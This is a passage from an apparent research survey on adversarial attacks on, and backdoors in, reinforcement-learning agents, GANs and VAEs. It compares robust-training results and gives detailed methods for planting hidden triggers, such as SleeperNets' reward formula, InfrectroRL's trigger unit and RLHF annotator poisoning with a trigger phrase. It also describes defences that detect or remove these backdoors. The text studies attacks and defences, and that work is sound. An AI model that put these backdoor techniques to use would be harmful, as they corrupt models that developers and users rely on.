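The table combines tests by PA-AD's developers in 2021 with tests by Li and colleagues in 2025. Both used the same budgets, 0.05 for Walker and 0.15 for Ant in normalised units. "Attacked" is the lowest average return under any attack tested. Both sets of attacks included SA-RL and PA-AD.

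| Training | Test | Walker, no attack | Walker, attacked | Ant, no attack | Ant, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 2025 | 4,662 | 336 | 5,381 | −3,107 |
| SA-PPO | 2021 | 4,487 | 1,042 | 4,292 | −1,296 |
| SA-PPO | 2025 | 4,875 | 997 | 5,367 | 2,355 |
| ATLA with memory and SA penalty | 2021 | 3,842 | 1,224 | 5,359 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 2021 | 4,178 | 2,248 | 5,469 | 2,986 |
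| RADIAL-PPO | 2025 | 2,531 | 426 | 4,358 | 2,364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2025 | 4,226 | 1,064 | 4,069 | 1,830 |
| BAR-PPO | 2025 | 4,732 | 2,699 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

The two results for SA-PPO on Ant differ by more than 3,600, although the method, robot and budget are the same. Weaker attackers in 2025 probably don't explain the difference, because PA-AD damaged ordinary PPO on Ant more in that test than in the earlier one. Li and colleagues tuned each method's penalty and reported the median of 17 trained agents, so the difference may come from tuning or luck in training. Either would make small differences between methods meaningless.

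WocaR's results are also inconsistent. Liang and colleagues reported that it beat PA-ATLA by 20 per cent on Walker, but in the 2025 test it kept less than half of what PA-ATLA had kept in 2021. Li and colleagues' main comparison leaves out ATLA and PA-ATLA. Going by the 2021 figures, PA-ATLA does better under attack than BAR-PPO on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, but worse on Walker. BAR-PPO may still be the more practical choice, because it doesn't need a second agent to learn the attack.

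### What a common benchmark shows

RoAd-RL, the test library by Mohan and colleagues, addresses part of this problem by running all 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence under the same conditions. The defences need no retraining and process each observation before it reaches the agent. Scores are again shares of the undefended agent's return without an attack.

| Defence | Lander, DQN, gradient sign | Lander, SAC, PGD | Motorway, SAC, PGD |
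| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.79 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Average of last three observations | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Median of last five observations | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Added Gaussian noise | 0.73 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Clipping of outliers | −0.45 | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| Attack detector | −2.02 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

Some defences did far more damage than the attacks. The detector replaces any suspicious observation with the last one it accepted, so the agent acts on old information. With the detector, the DQN lander scored almost the same under three different attacks, so the detector itself must have caused most of the damage. Researchers could easily miss this if they tested defences only under attack.

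Averaging over time nearly halved the SAC agent's return on the motorway, although Mohan and colleagues describe the defence as consistently strong. Even its success on the lander is uncertain, because the attacks targeted the agent's network without taking the defence into account. An adaptive attacker could choose a perturbation that survives the averaging, such as a steady push in one direction. RoAd-RL doesn't yet cover adversarial training or certificates, so its results can't resolve the disagreements about SA-PPO and WocaR.

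### Natural changes to the picture

A robust agent should also cope with ordinary changes, such as a dimmer screen. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, found that agents trained with SA-DQN or RADIAL coped worse than normally trained agents with compression artefacts and changes in brightness, contrast and rotation.

Robust training gives no protection against such changes because they are far larger than those it prepares agents for. Raising the brightness by a tenth of the full range changes every pixel by about 25 levels, while the original SA-DQN and RADIAL agents were trained to withstand changes of one level. This explains why they might do no better than ordinary agents, but not why they did worse. Perhaps an agent that has learned to ignore small differences relies more on coarse features of the picture, which changes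 in brightness and rotation affect.

Results on new game levels are more favourable. Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of several games and tested them on new ones. In Fruitbot, RADIAL and ordinary PPO both scored 26.1 on new levels without an attack. Under PGD with a budget of five brightness levels, RADIAL scored 25.8 and PPO scored 8.5. In Jumper, RADIAL scored slightly lower than PPO without an attack, at 3.9 compared with 4.2. Li and colleagues suggest, from an analysis of how agents learn, that enough robustness may help an agent generalise. But a new level rearranges familiar objects, whereas a change in brightness alters how they all look, so an agent could well handle one and fail at the other.

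### Open questions for deep reinforcement learning

It is unclear which perturbation budgets matter in practice. In the robot experiments, the attacker could change every sensor reading by the same normalised amount, whereas a real attacker might reach only some of the sensors but change those by much more. A printed patch does this to a camera image, and Liang and colleagues say their method doesn't cover this threat. Bound-based training could in principle use a different set $B(s)$ for each threat, but the bounds get looser as the set gets larger, and nobody knows whether they would still be useful for a patch.

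Long tasks are a problem for every guarantee described here. It might be easier to certify a more limited claim, such as that a robot won't hit anyone in the next two seconds, and to renew the certificate as it moves. This would require bounds not only on the robot's network but also on how the world responds to the robot, which are hard to obtain in traffic.

Most tests still take place in games and simulators. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) classified more than 50 papers and found that researchers had tested reinforcement learning against only some of the known attacks on classifiers. In 2025, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still listed generalisation, computing requirements and scalability as areas needing improvement. Realistic tests are particularly difficult with learned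 attackers, which have to make an agent fail many times before they become strong. A developer can't do that with a real car on a public road, so the attacker has to train in a simulator. If its attack then fails on the road, the car may be robust or the simulator may be inaccurate.

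## Can these models be corrupted during training?

All three kinds of model can be corrupted during training, usually with little effect on their ordinary behaviour. In the attack on an agent that needed the fewest changes, the attacker altered only about six observations in a million. These attacks require more access than perturbing an input does, but the supplier of a ready-made model already has that access. Defenders can detect or remove some backdoors, mainly when they can guess what the attacker wants or have the resources to retrain the model.

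### A generator with a hidden output

A backdoored generator produces normal pictures from ordinary latent codes, so its user notices nothing, but it produces whatever the attacker chose when given a trigger code. Pasquini and colleagues had to search a normally trained generator for a code that produced the picture they wanted, whereas here the attacker decides during training which code produces which picture.

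Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, trained such generators with two discriminators. The usual discriminator $D$ compares pictures made from ordinary codes $z$ with the real training data. The extra one, $D_b$, compares pictures made from trigger codes $z_b$ with data that the attacker has chosen. The generator maximises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(G(z))\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D_b(G(z_b))\big].$$

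To make a trigger code, the attacker sets the last coordinate of an ordinary code to −100. A standard Gaussian practically never gives a value beyond 10, so no user will produce the trigger by accident. In one test, a generator of CIFAR-10 photographs produced handwritten digits when triggered. The FID of its ordinary pictures was only 1.6 per cent higher than a clean GAN's.

Salem and colleagues also put backdoors in autoencoders, using a small coloured square in a corner of the input picture as the trigger. For some training batches, they added the square and replaced the correct reconstruction with the one they wanted. On CelebA, faces with the square came out as negatives, with a mean squared error of 0.0036 from a perfect negative. The error on faces without the square rose only from about 0.0027 to 0.0031. The same square works on every picture, while Kos and colleagues had to compute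 a new perturbation for each one. Salem and colleagues attacked ordinary autoencoders, but their method changes only the target of the reconstruction loss, so it should also work on a VAE.

### Adding a backdoor to a finished generator

An attacker may find it easier to alter a finished generator than to train one. In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) began with two crude methods. Adding the attacker's pictures to the training set worked reasonably well only when they made up at least 10 per cent of it, and by then the generator's ordinary pictures were poor. A switch that sends trigger codes to a second generator works perfectly. Anyone who inspects the model's structure can see the switch, but a customer who can only query the model over the internet would have no way to find it.

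Their own method starts from an honest generator $G$ and needs none of its training data. It trains a copy $G^*$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\|G^*(z) - G(z)\|_2^2\big] + \lambda\,\|G^*(z_b) - x_t\|_2^2.$$

The left-hand term makes the copy imitate the original on ordinary codes. The right-hand term pulls the output for the trigger code $z_b$ towards the attacker's picture $x_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker can retrain the existing weights, or freeze them and train extra units added alongside. The second method is called expansion. Rawat and colleagues also trained generators from scratch, using the usual GAN loss as the left-hand term.

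The table shows their results for CIFAR-10, with a drawing of a devil's face as the attacker's picture. Distances are squared differences from that drawing. Except in a few extra tests, each backdoored generator's trigger was an ordinary-looking random code with 100 coordinates.

| Generator | Distance at the trigger | FID of ordinary pictures | Closest of a million samples | Closest found by gradient search |
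| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | None | 51.4 | 1,078 | 263 |
| Two discriminators, as in BAAAN | 1.02 | 54.3 | 337 | 0.22 |
| Trained from scratch | 2.26 | 53.6 | 857 | 0.51 |
| Retrained | 0.003 | 51.5 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| Expanded | 0.003 | 51.6 | 1,078 | 363 |

All four attacks reproduced the drawing closely. Retraining and expansion barely changed the FID, but a low FID doesn't show that every picture is unchanged, so Rawat and colleagues also measured how far each ordinary output had moved from the uncorrupted generator's output for the same code. The average squared difference was 1.3 after retraining and 0.003 after expansion, compared with 1,078 between the devil's face and the closest of a million samples from the uncorrupted generator.

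### Why sampling misses the trigger

None of the million sampled pictures resembled the devil's face. A neural network's output changes continuously with its input, so codes very close to the trigger must also produce something like the attacker's picture, but these codes fill a tiny part of the code space. Even if every code whose 100 coordinates were all positive produced the attacker's picture, a random code would do so with a probability of $2^{-100}$, or about 1 in $10^{30}$. At a million samples a second, the defender would need about 40 million billion years on average to find one.

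A defender who knows what to look for can instead search for the code by gradient descent, as in GAN inversion. This search found the hidden picture in every attacked CIFAR-10 generator except the one expanded with extra units. There it stopped at an output with a distance of 363 from the picture, although a code existed that gave a distance of 0.003, so the optimiser must have failed. Rawat and colleagues suspect vanishing gradients. Searching for codes that strongly affected the added units worked better, but a real defender wouldn't know which units those were. On a much smaller VAE trained on MNIST, the plain search exposed even the expansion attack.

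The search has two other weaknesses. The defender has to guess the attacker's picture, and finding it does not prove that anyone tampered with the model, since Pasquini and colleagues made untampered generators reproduce pictures unlike their training data. The result is informative only when compared with that of an untampered generator of the same design, as in the table (263 against less than 1).

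### Backdoors in large generators

Rawat and colleagues also attacked StyleGAN, which takes more than 41 days to train on one high-end graphics processor. They made it produce a stop sign instead of a face, using less than one day of computation on the same kind of processor. StyleGAN feeds copies of its intermediate code to 18 points in the network, but Rawat and colleagues replaced this copying step with a trained layer that could send different values to each point. The new layer increased the number of weights by 18 per cent and changed ordinary pictures by just over 2 per cent per pixel on average. In the smaller expanded models, blocks of zeros in the weights revealed the attack, but the StyleGAN layer had no such pattern.

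It is less clear what an attacker gains from a picture that almost nobody will see. An insider might control the codes, or the attacker might know which codes the victim will draw. Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and suppliers often publish sample code that fixes it. An attacker could supply both the sample code and the generator, and choose a trigger that the victim is sure to draw. Rawat and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of offensive output could force a company to discard every product trained on the generator's pictures. That depends on the company's policy, and a strict policy might also rule out generators that nobody has tampered with.

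The defender can try to remove the backdoor without finding it. Rawat and colleagues disabled half of the units in one layer of their MNIST generators, starting with those least active on ordinary codes. This destroyed the hidden picture in all but the BAAAN model and had little effect on ordinary output. They also trained new generators to imitate the suspect ones on ordinary codes only. When given the trigger, the new generators did not produce anything close to the devil's face. This second method worked for all four attacks, but it takes considerable computation, and the researchers did not try it on StyleGAN.

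### Poisoned pictures passed to other models

Many image pipelines feed one model's output into another, so a backdoor in the first might spread to the second. In *VagueGAN*, Faisal and Jhuma (2025) added a network called PoisonerNet to a GAN. During training, PoisonerNet slightly alters each input picture with a set probability, such as 0.3. An edge map of the GAN's output then guides Stable Diffusion. They report that the effects of the poisoning carried over to Stable Diffusion and that poisoned pictures sometimes looked better than clean ones.

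The evidence for a backdoor is weak, because Faisal and Jhuma trained on a single picture and used their own proxy for success. PoisonerNet also learns to make the discriminator err, which is different from making the generator produce a picture of the attacker's choice. The better-looking results may come from the edge detection, since they used one method for clean pictures and another for poisoned ones.

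Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, studied a more specific risk. Developers with few photographs can use Stable Diffusion to generate variations and then train a classifier on the enlarged set. The attacker poisons some generated pictures of one class but keeps their labels correct, so a person checking them sees nothing wrong. During generation, the attacker changes the noisy latent code $z_t$ to

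$$z_t' = (1+w)\,z_t + b,$$

with the same $w$ and $b$ for every poisoned picture. The remaining denoising steps make the change harder to see. A classifier trained on the pictures learns to associate this change with the class.

Triggers added directly to the pixels worked less well on generated pictures than on photographs. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to generated pictures remaining easier for a clean classifier to recognise after the trigger is added, so that a classifier trained on them has less need to learn the trigger. On a small set taken from ImageNet, the clean classifier's average confidence in the correct class was 0.33 for photographs with a pixel trigger and 0.45 for generated pictures with one. The latent trigger lowered the figure for generated pictures to 0.38. On pictures of pets, however, the pixel-trigger figures were 0.29 for photographs and 0.30 for generated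 pictures, too close to explain much. Xiang and colleagues report that the latent trigger raised the attack's success rate by 46 per cent on average, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. The attack corrupts the classifier and uses the image generator only to poison it.

### How altered rewards change the best action

In reinforcement learning, an attacker can change what the agent learns by altering only the rewards. Suppose a delivery robot at its depot can wait for a reward of 1 or set out to a customer for a reward of 0. At the customer's door it receives a reward of 3 and returns to the depot. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Delivering forever is worth $V = 0.9\,(3 + 0.9V)$, which gives 14.2, so the robot should deliver. If an attacker lowers the reward at the customer's door from 3 to 2, delivering is worth 9.5 and the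 robot should wait, even though the rewards at the depot, where it makes the choice, are unchanged.

The attacker can calculate how much to change. Let $\pi^\dagger$ be the policy they want, here permanent waiting, and let $V^{\pi^\dagger}(s)$ be the return from following it from state $s$. The attacker lowers the reward of every other action $a$ by slightly more than

$$\max\big(0,\; Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a) - V^{\pi^\dagger}(s)\big).$$

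If the robot makes one delivery and then waits forever, its return is $0.9 \times (3 + 0.9 \times 10) = 10.8$, compared with 10 for waiting throughout. A penalty of just over 0.8 for setting out is therefore enough to make waiting the better choice. This rule works for any target policy, because an agent that follows $\pi^\dagger$ never collects the altered rewards, so its return stays the same. An attacker who poisons the rewards while the robot is learning also has to alter fewer of them over time, because the robot sets out less and less often.

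An attacker might instead alter the transitions. To make the robot prefer waiting, the attacker would have to make about 45 per cent of its trips end back at the depot without payment. Changing transitions doesn't always suffice, since an action may bring an immediate reward too large for any later outcome to outweigh. Rakhsha and Radanovic (2020) studied both kinds of tampering in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*. They proved upper and lower bounds on how much tampering an attack requires, both for agents that plan in a poisoned environment and for agents that learn in one, and found that an attacker can teach any target policy under mild conditions.

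Developers often change rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, so altered rewards are not suspicious in themselves. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), the earlier conference version of the same work, notes that reward shaping is meant to leave the best policy unchanged. A defender would therefore have to check whether the changes alter the best policy, which is hard without knowing the true rewards.

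Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to fine-tune language models, gives an attacker another way to poison rewards. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest annotator can therefore influence the rewards without breaking into any computer. Researchers have shown that mislabelling a small share of the comparisons can make a reward model score harmful answers higher whenever a prompt contains a chosen phrase, and that the language model can learn to produce such answers in response to that phrase. The language model is generally harder to corrupt than the reward model, because the effect of the mislabelled comparisons has to survive a further stage of training.

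### Backdoors in agents

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) installed backdoors in agents for six Atari games. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen. During training, the attacker occasionally added the patch to an observation and replaced the reward with +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it took any other. Both values are within the normal range of rewards. In a stronger version of the attack, the attacker also chose the agent's action.

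The attack needed to poison only 20,000 of 80 million observations, or 0.025 per cent. With the patch on screen, the attacked agents took the target action 99 to 100 per cent of the time. In Breakout, one agent was attacked only through its observations and rewards. When shown the patch, it lost a life after 26 frames on average, compared with 723 for a normal agent shown the same patch. Without the patch, the attacked agent survived for 621 frames and the normal one for 613.

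Fixed rewards don't always work, because the agent also considers future rewards. Suppose an attacker wants a driving agent to brake when it sees the trigger, and gives it a reward of 1 for braking and −1 for driving on. Braking leads to a state worth 0 and driving on to one worth 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, braking is worth 1 and driving on is worth $-1 + 9 = 8$, so the agent ignores the trigger. Larger rewards can distort ordinary behaviour, for example by making a slow route attractive because it offers more chances to collect them. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved that fixed rewards of any size fail in two small environments of this kind.

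Their solution was to cancel the future. When the agent takes action $a$ in a triggered state and moves to state $s'$, the attacker sets the reward to

$$\mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s'),$$

where $a^+$ is the target action and the first term is 1 if the agent takes it and 0 otherwise. Braking is now worth $1 - 0 + 0 = 1$, and driving on is worth $0 - 9 + 9 = 0$. The attacker also corrects the previous reward, so that the trigger doesn't make a state more or less worth reaching.

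Rathbun and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal under these poisoned rewards takes the target action in every triggered state and is optimal for the original task in all other states. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally, that the attacker knows the value of each state, and that training finds an optimal policy, which deep reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to do. SleeperNets, the practical attack, estimates each state's value after the episode ends, using the rewards that followed that state.

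In six environments, including Atari games, simulated driving and bitcoin trading, SleeperNets made agents take the target action 100 per cent of the time. These agents' average return on the original task was at least 96.5 per cent of a clean agent's. A version of TrojDRL that couldn't choose the agent's actions succeeded 57 per cent of the time on a motorway-merging task and 99.8 per cent in Breakout. SleeperNets poisoned less than 0.05 per cent of observations, and only 0.0006 per cent in the trading task, because it stopped poisoning whenever the backdoor was working perfectly.

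The theory may not fully explain these results. In one set of tests on the motorway task, Rathbun and colleagues switched off the subtraction of future value in triggered states, and SleeperNets still succeeded nearly every time. They attribute this to the attacker seeing a whole episode before deciding what to change.

### Backdoors without access to the training run

TrojDRL and SleeperNets change little data, but the attacker has to be inside the training process or control the environment. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) looked for attacks that need less access. In their TrojanentRL attack, the attacker publishes a corrupted version of the rollout buffer, a software component that stores the agent's recent experience. The component adds the backdoor during training, and adds it again if the developer retrains the agent with the same software. Vyas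 and colleagues conclude that retraining can't remove the backdoor, but their argument doesn't hold if the developer retrains with a clean copy of the component.

Their other attack, InfrectroRL, edits a trained agent's weights and needs no data. It turns one unit in the first layer into a switch that responds only to the trigger pixels. Suppose the trigger is nine white pixels, each with a brightness of 1. If the unit's weights are 1 for those pixels and 0 for all others, and its bias is −8.5, it is active only when the nine pixels' total brightness exceeds 8.5. Selected units in later layers amplify the signal until it forces the target action.

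In six Atari games, InfrectroRL triggered the target action at least 99 per cent of the time. The units it takes over no longer perform their original function, and without the trigger, the agent's performance ranged from 85 to 100 per cent of a clean agent's. Vyas and colleagues proved a limit on this loss of performance, but only for a network with one hidden layer.

Vyas and colleagues describe both attacks as equal to or better than earlier ones, but their comparison with TrojDRL is doubtful. In their tests, TrojDRL produced the target action only 27 per cent of the time in Breakout, about what choosing randomly among the game's four actions would give. Kiourti and colleagues reported at least 99 per cent, and Rathbun and colleagues got 99.8 per cent with a weaker version. Vyas and colleagues may have used settings that didn't suit TrojDRL.

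### Can a defender find the backdoor?

Some defences for classifiers look for poisoned examples in the training data. Kiourti and colleagues tried one that groups examples by the activity they cause in the network's last layer, which should put poisoned examples in a separate group. It failed on their Breakout agent, perhaps because so few observations contained the trigger. Even when they raised the share of observations with the trigger to 10 per cent, the poisoned observations were still grouped with clean ones. The agent apparently took the target action for two different reasons in ordinary play, so finding two groups didn't indicate an attack.

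Neural Cleanse, another defence for classifiers, examines the finished model. For each possible output, it searches for a small pattern that would produce that output regardless of the rest of the input. On the Breakout agent, it recovered a patch close to the real trigger. It failed when Kiourti and colleagues had trained the agent to act at random on seeing the patch, because there was no single target action. Checking every output is practical for a game with four actions, but not for a generator that can produce countless pictures or a robot with continuous controls.

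In tests by Vyas and colleagues, BIRD and SHINE, two defences made for agents, did well against TrojDRL but failed against InfrectroRL. The table gives the average return after each defence tried to remove the backdoor.

| Game | TrojDRL, after BIRD | TrojDRL, after SHINE | InfrectroRL, after BIRD | InfrectroRL, after SHINE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 20.0 | 20.9 | −19.9 | −20.4 |
| Breakout | 275 | 330 | 16.9 | 5.0 |
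| Space Invaders | 548 | 545 | 264 | 190 |

Vyas and colleagues argue that the defences fail because they look for triggers in the observations, and suggest examining the activity of the network's units instead. In InfrectroRL, each altered unit should be nearly inactive until the trigger appears, much like the inactive units that Rawat and colleagues removed from generators. An attacker who knows about this check could try to spread the backdoor over units that ordinary inputs also activate.

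SleeperNets may be easier to spot during training. In the braking example, it would set a reward of −9 for driving on, which stands out if ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 1. Rathbun and colleagues suggest scanning for such outliers. The attacker could keep the rewards within the normal range but would then lose the guarantee.

The next table compares the access each attack needs with the evidence on detection and removal.

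| Attack | What the attacker must control | Training data changed | What has worked against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAAAN, on GANs | The whole training process | A second dataset for the trigger codes | Searching for a known picture; training an imitation |
| Retraining a generator | The finished model | None | Searching for a known picture; removing inactive units; training an imitation |
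| Expanding a generator | The finished model | None | Inspecting the weights of small models; removing inactive units; training an imitation |
| TrojDRL | Observations and rewards | 0.025% of observations | Neural Cleanse, if there is one target action; BIRD and SHINE |
| SleeperNets | Observations and rewards, with whole episodes visible | Under 0.05% of observations | No tested defence; scanning for extreme rewards is a proposal |
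| InfrectroRL | The finished model | None | Neither BIRD nor SHINE |

The small percentages for agents can mislead, because agents train on so much data. For TrojDRL, 0.025 per cent meant 20,000 poisoned observations, each with a reward that depended on the agent's action. An outsider who contributes a few files to a dataset couldn't do this. Tampering with a finished generator or agent takes less access and often less computation. Checking that a downloaded file is the one its developer released may therefore prevent more attacks than searching it for triggers, though it doesn't help when the developer is the attacker.

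## Why have these models been attacked less than classifiers?

The most likely reason differs between the three kinds of model. Experiments on reinforcement-learning agents are expensive and hard to repeat. A plain GAN has no correct output for an attacker to corrupt. Many attacks on VAEs and image-editing GANs are published under other names, so a survey of "attacks" can miss them. Researchers have proposed other reasons, usually briefly and without testing them.

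Some classifiers also get little attention. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews attacks on models that take rows of a table as input, such as loan applications. Most of that work concerns classifiers, yet the review calls the field "fragmented and relatively underdeveloped". Attacks on image classifiers have been studied more than attacks on other classifiers, so architecture can't be the whole explanation.

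### Were the models too new?

In their survey of attacks on language processing, Zhang and colleagues suggested that attackers had overlooked GANs and VAEs because training them takes "more sophisticated skill". Aryal and colleagues wrote that GANs, VAEs and deep reinforcement learning were still in development, and that this had limited attacks.

An attacker usually needs only a trained model, not the skill to train one. Tabacof and colleagues attacked VAEs about three years after Kingma and Welling introduced them, and Chu and colleagues attacked CycleGAN in the year it appeared. The newness of these models could explain a delay of a few years, but it doesn't explain well why they were still attacked less than classifiers in 2021, when GANs were seven years old and anyone could download a good one.

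Some of these models may have been attacked less because they didn't yet work well enough to be worth attacking. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues remark that attacking a bad model is uninteresting, and they tuned their VAEs until the ordinary reconstructions looked good. Text GANs would often have failed that test in 2019. They are hard to train because the discriminator's gradient can't pass directly through a choice between words. This also makes gradient attacks on text harder, so it's difficult to say whether the quality of the models or the difficulty of attacking them discouraged attackers.

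### Is success too hard to define?

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that few people had attacked autoencoders "possibly because those attacks are hard both to perform and to assess". They are hard to assess because a reconstruction, unlike a label, has no sharp line between right and wrong.

Sun and colleagues' list of attacks on GANs and VAEs loosely fits this explanation. Six of its 16 papers are about determining whether a given record was in the training data, a yes-or-no question whose answer the researcher can check. But Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues published a measure that needs no success criterion in 2018, and the list was still short three years later. The explanation hardly applies to reinforcement learning, because every agent comes with a score.

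Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, make a broader version of the argument about large language models (LLMs). Early research on classifiers had a clear goal (a wrong label), a simple limit (such as 8 brightness levels per pixel) and an obvious measure (accuracy). Even so, a decade of work has not solved it. They argue that attacks on language models are worse in three respects:

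- **Definition.** Nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" answer, and there is no natural limit on the attacker. A limit makes sense for a classifier because the right answer depends on the input, and replacing a cat with a dog would prove nothing. A ban on bomb-making instructions applies whatever the input says.
- **Search.** Text comes in separate words, so gradients are a poor guide, and people still find better attacks by hand than programs do.
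- **Evaluation.** Researchers often ask a second language model to judge the answers. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still let through whatever the judge misses. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat.

A small perturbation budget has no obvious purpose in an attack on a GAN, because a forbidden picture is forbidden whatever latent code produces it. Pasquini and colleagues had to invent a different limit, that the code should look like a random draw. A VAE is closer to a classifier in this respect, because the original picture determines what the output should be.

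Rando and colleagues also discuss objections to their argument. One is that the problems look harder only because the field has moved from toy versions to real security. Another is that never giving a certain kind of answer may be easier than always giving the right one. They respond that "never" is itself hard to define and test, because an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack, to which they answer that resisting typical attacks is different from resisting the worst one. They want researchers to state in each paper whether its purpose is to expose a real security problem or to advance understanding, and they recommend small, formal problems for the second purpose.

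Rando and colleagues report that the field has moved towards language models despite these obstacles. If they are right, this is evidence against difficulty as an explanation for the neglect of GANs, VAEs and deep reinforcement learning, since researchers will evidently work on badly defined problems when the model matters enough to them. The same obstacles may have been enough to put people off attacking a VAE trained on house numbers, though this is a guess.

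### Did attackers lack a victim?

According to Kos and colleagues, a paper on attacking generative models had to describe a plausible situation in which somebody would want to attack one, and show an attack that works. They included the story about the kitten picture to meet the first requirement.

Papers on attacking classifiers often don't describe a realistic attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives defence against a real attacker as only one of three common reasons for studying the subject. Another is that robustness measures progress in machine learning separately from accuracy. A network can beat people at classifying ordinary pictures, yet do no better than guessing on slightly altered ones that people still classify easily. That is a scientific puzzle even if no one exploits it. Compressing a picture into 50 numbers and rebuilding it, as a variational autoencoder might,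 has no equally simple human standard for comparison.

Later events are consistent with Kos and colleagues' view. Once image generators gave artists and people in photographs a reason to disrupt an encoder, researchers produced many tools to do it, and *CAT* compared nine of them. But the generators had become popular by then and would probably have attracted research anyway. The lack of a victim probably doesn't explain why reinforcement learning has been attacked less, because robots and cars were obvious targets from the start.

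### Did weak attacks pass for robustness?

According to Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, attacking an autoencoder is more involved than attacking a classifier, partly because the attack has to change a whole output picture rather than one or two output values. A 64-by-64-pixel colour photograph has 12,288 values.

These models can be difficult to attack. The latent attack on the 16-step DRAW model failed where an output attack succeeded, and Ramanaik and colleagues later found that vanishing gradients had made some autoencoders look more robust than they were. Similarly, SA-RL did little more damage to agents on Atari than random noise did.

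Weak attacks don't necessarily explain why there are fewer papers on these models. A researcher whose attack fails may well drop the project and never publish the result. Among classifiers, though, misleading evidence of robustness led to more papers. Researchers proposed a series of defences, which were then broken in papers such as those by Athalye and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues. Some of the neglected models were also easy to attack. A single gradient step disrupted every StarGAN edit that Ruiz and colleagues tried, and Huang and colleagues' one-step attacks on Atari agents worked immediately.

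### Cost and luck in reinforcement learning

*Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) calculates the computing time needed to show that Rainbow, a new Atari agent, was better than its predecessors. Training on one game took about five days on a specialised processor, so five runs on each of 57 games took 1,425 days of processor time, excluding tuning. One such processor cost about $6,000, roughly 20 times the average monthly minimum wage in South America.

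Five training runs may be too few to compare algorithms reliably. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained the same algorithm ten times on the HalfCheetah robot, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a standard test gave *p* = 0.0016, as if the groups had used different algorithms. Some researchers have responded by training many more agents. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SA-PPO, trained each robot at least 15 times with their method and with ordinary PPO.

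The number of runs needed follows from a standard formula. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two methods whose scores vary from run to run with standard deviation $\sigma$, each method needs about

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. Here $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm, $1-\beta$ is the chance of detecting a real difference, and the $z$ values come from the standard Gaussian. With the usual choices of 5 and 80 per cent, the bracket equals 2.8. If $\sigma$ is 5 percentage points, a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs and a gain of 2 points takes 98. These figures match *What Broke & Why* (2026), which reports that about a hundred runs are needed to confirm a 2-point gain when training language models by reinforcement learning. With five runs per method, the smallest difference one could detect reliably would be about 9 points.

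This burden falls mainly on defences, which require training new agents, and on attackers that must be trained. Perturbing the frames that a finished agent sees takes little compute, and a fall in Pong score from 21 to −21 is obvious without a hundred runs. The dates are consistent with this, since attacks on single frames appeared in 2017, before Gleave and colleagues' adversarial policies in 2019 and SA-RL in 2021.

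### Shared benchmarks and a supply of targets

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, call the lack of standard benchmarks "a key bottleneck" in robust reinforcement learning. Researchers have tended to test each method in its own environment, which may favor it. Robust Gymnasium offers more than 60 tasks and can add random or adversarial disturbances to the agent's observations, rewards or actions, or to the environment itself. In one version, a language model acts as the attacker. It receives a description of the task and the current state and reward, then writes a false state for the agent.

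Mohan and colleagues likewise found no widely used equivalent of the libraries that classifier researchers share. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a learned model of their environment, points out that attacks on agents are also more complicated to evaluate, because a perturbation affects later states and the return as well as the action.

A benchmark makes the next paper easier to produce, but a field may also get benchmarks because many people already work in it. The review of attacks on tabular models gives some support to the idea that a lack of benchmarks holds research back, since the available datasets are listed in it as a significant barrier for models that are mostly classifiers.

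Research on classifiers also gave attackers a steady supply of defences to break. Carlini, in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving*, put the number of defences submitted to each of three recent machine-learning conferences at between 50 and 100, more than the qualified reviewers could handle. Every flawed defence that was published was an opportunity for another attack paper, often on a dataset that everyone already had. Few people were publishing defences for VAEs, so attackers had few to break. This difference could keep VAEs less studied long after the original cause had gone, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

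### Attacks under other names

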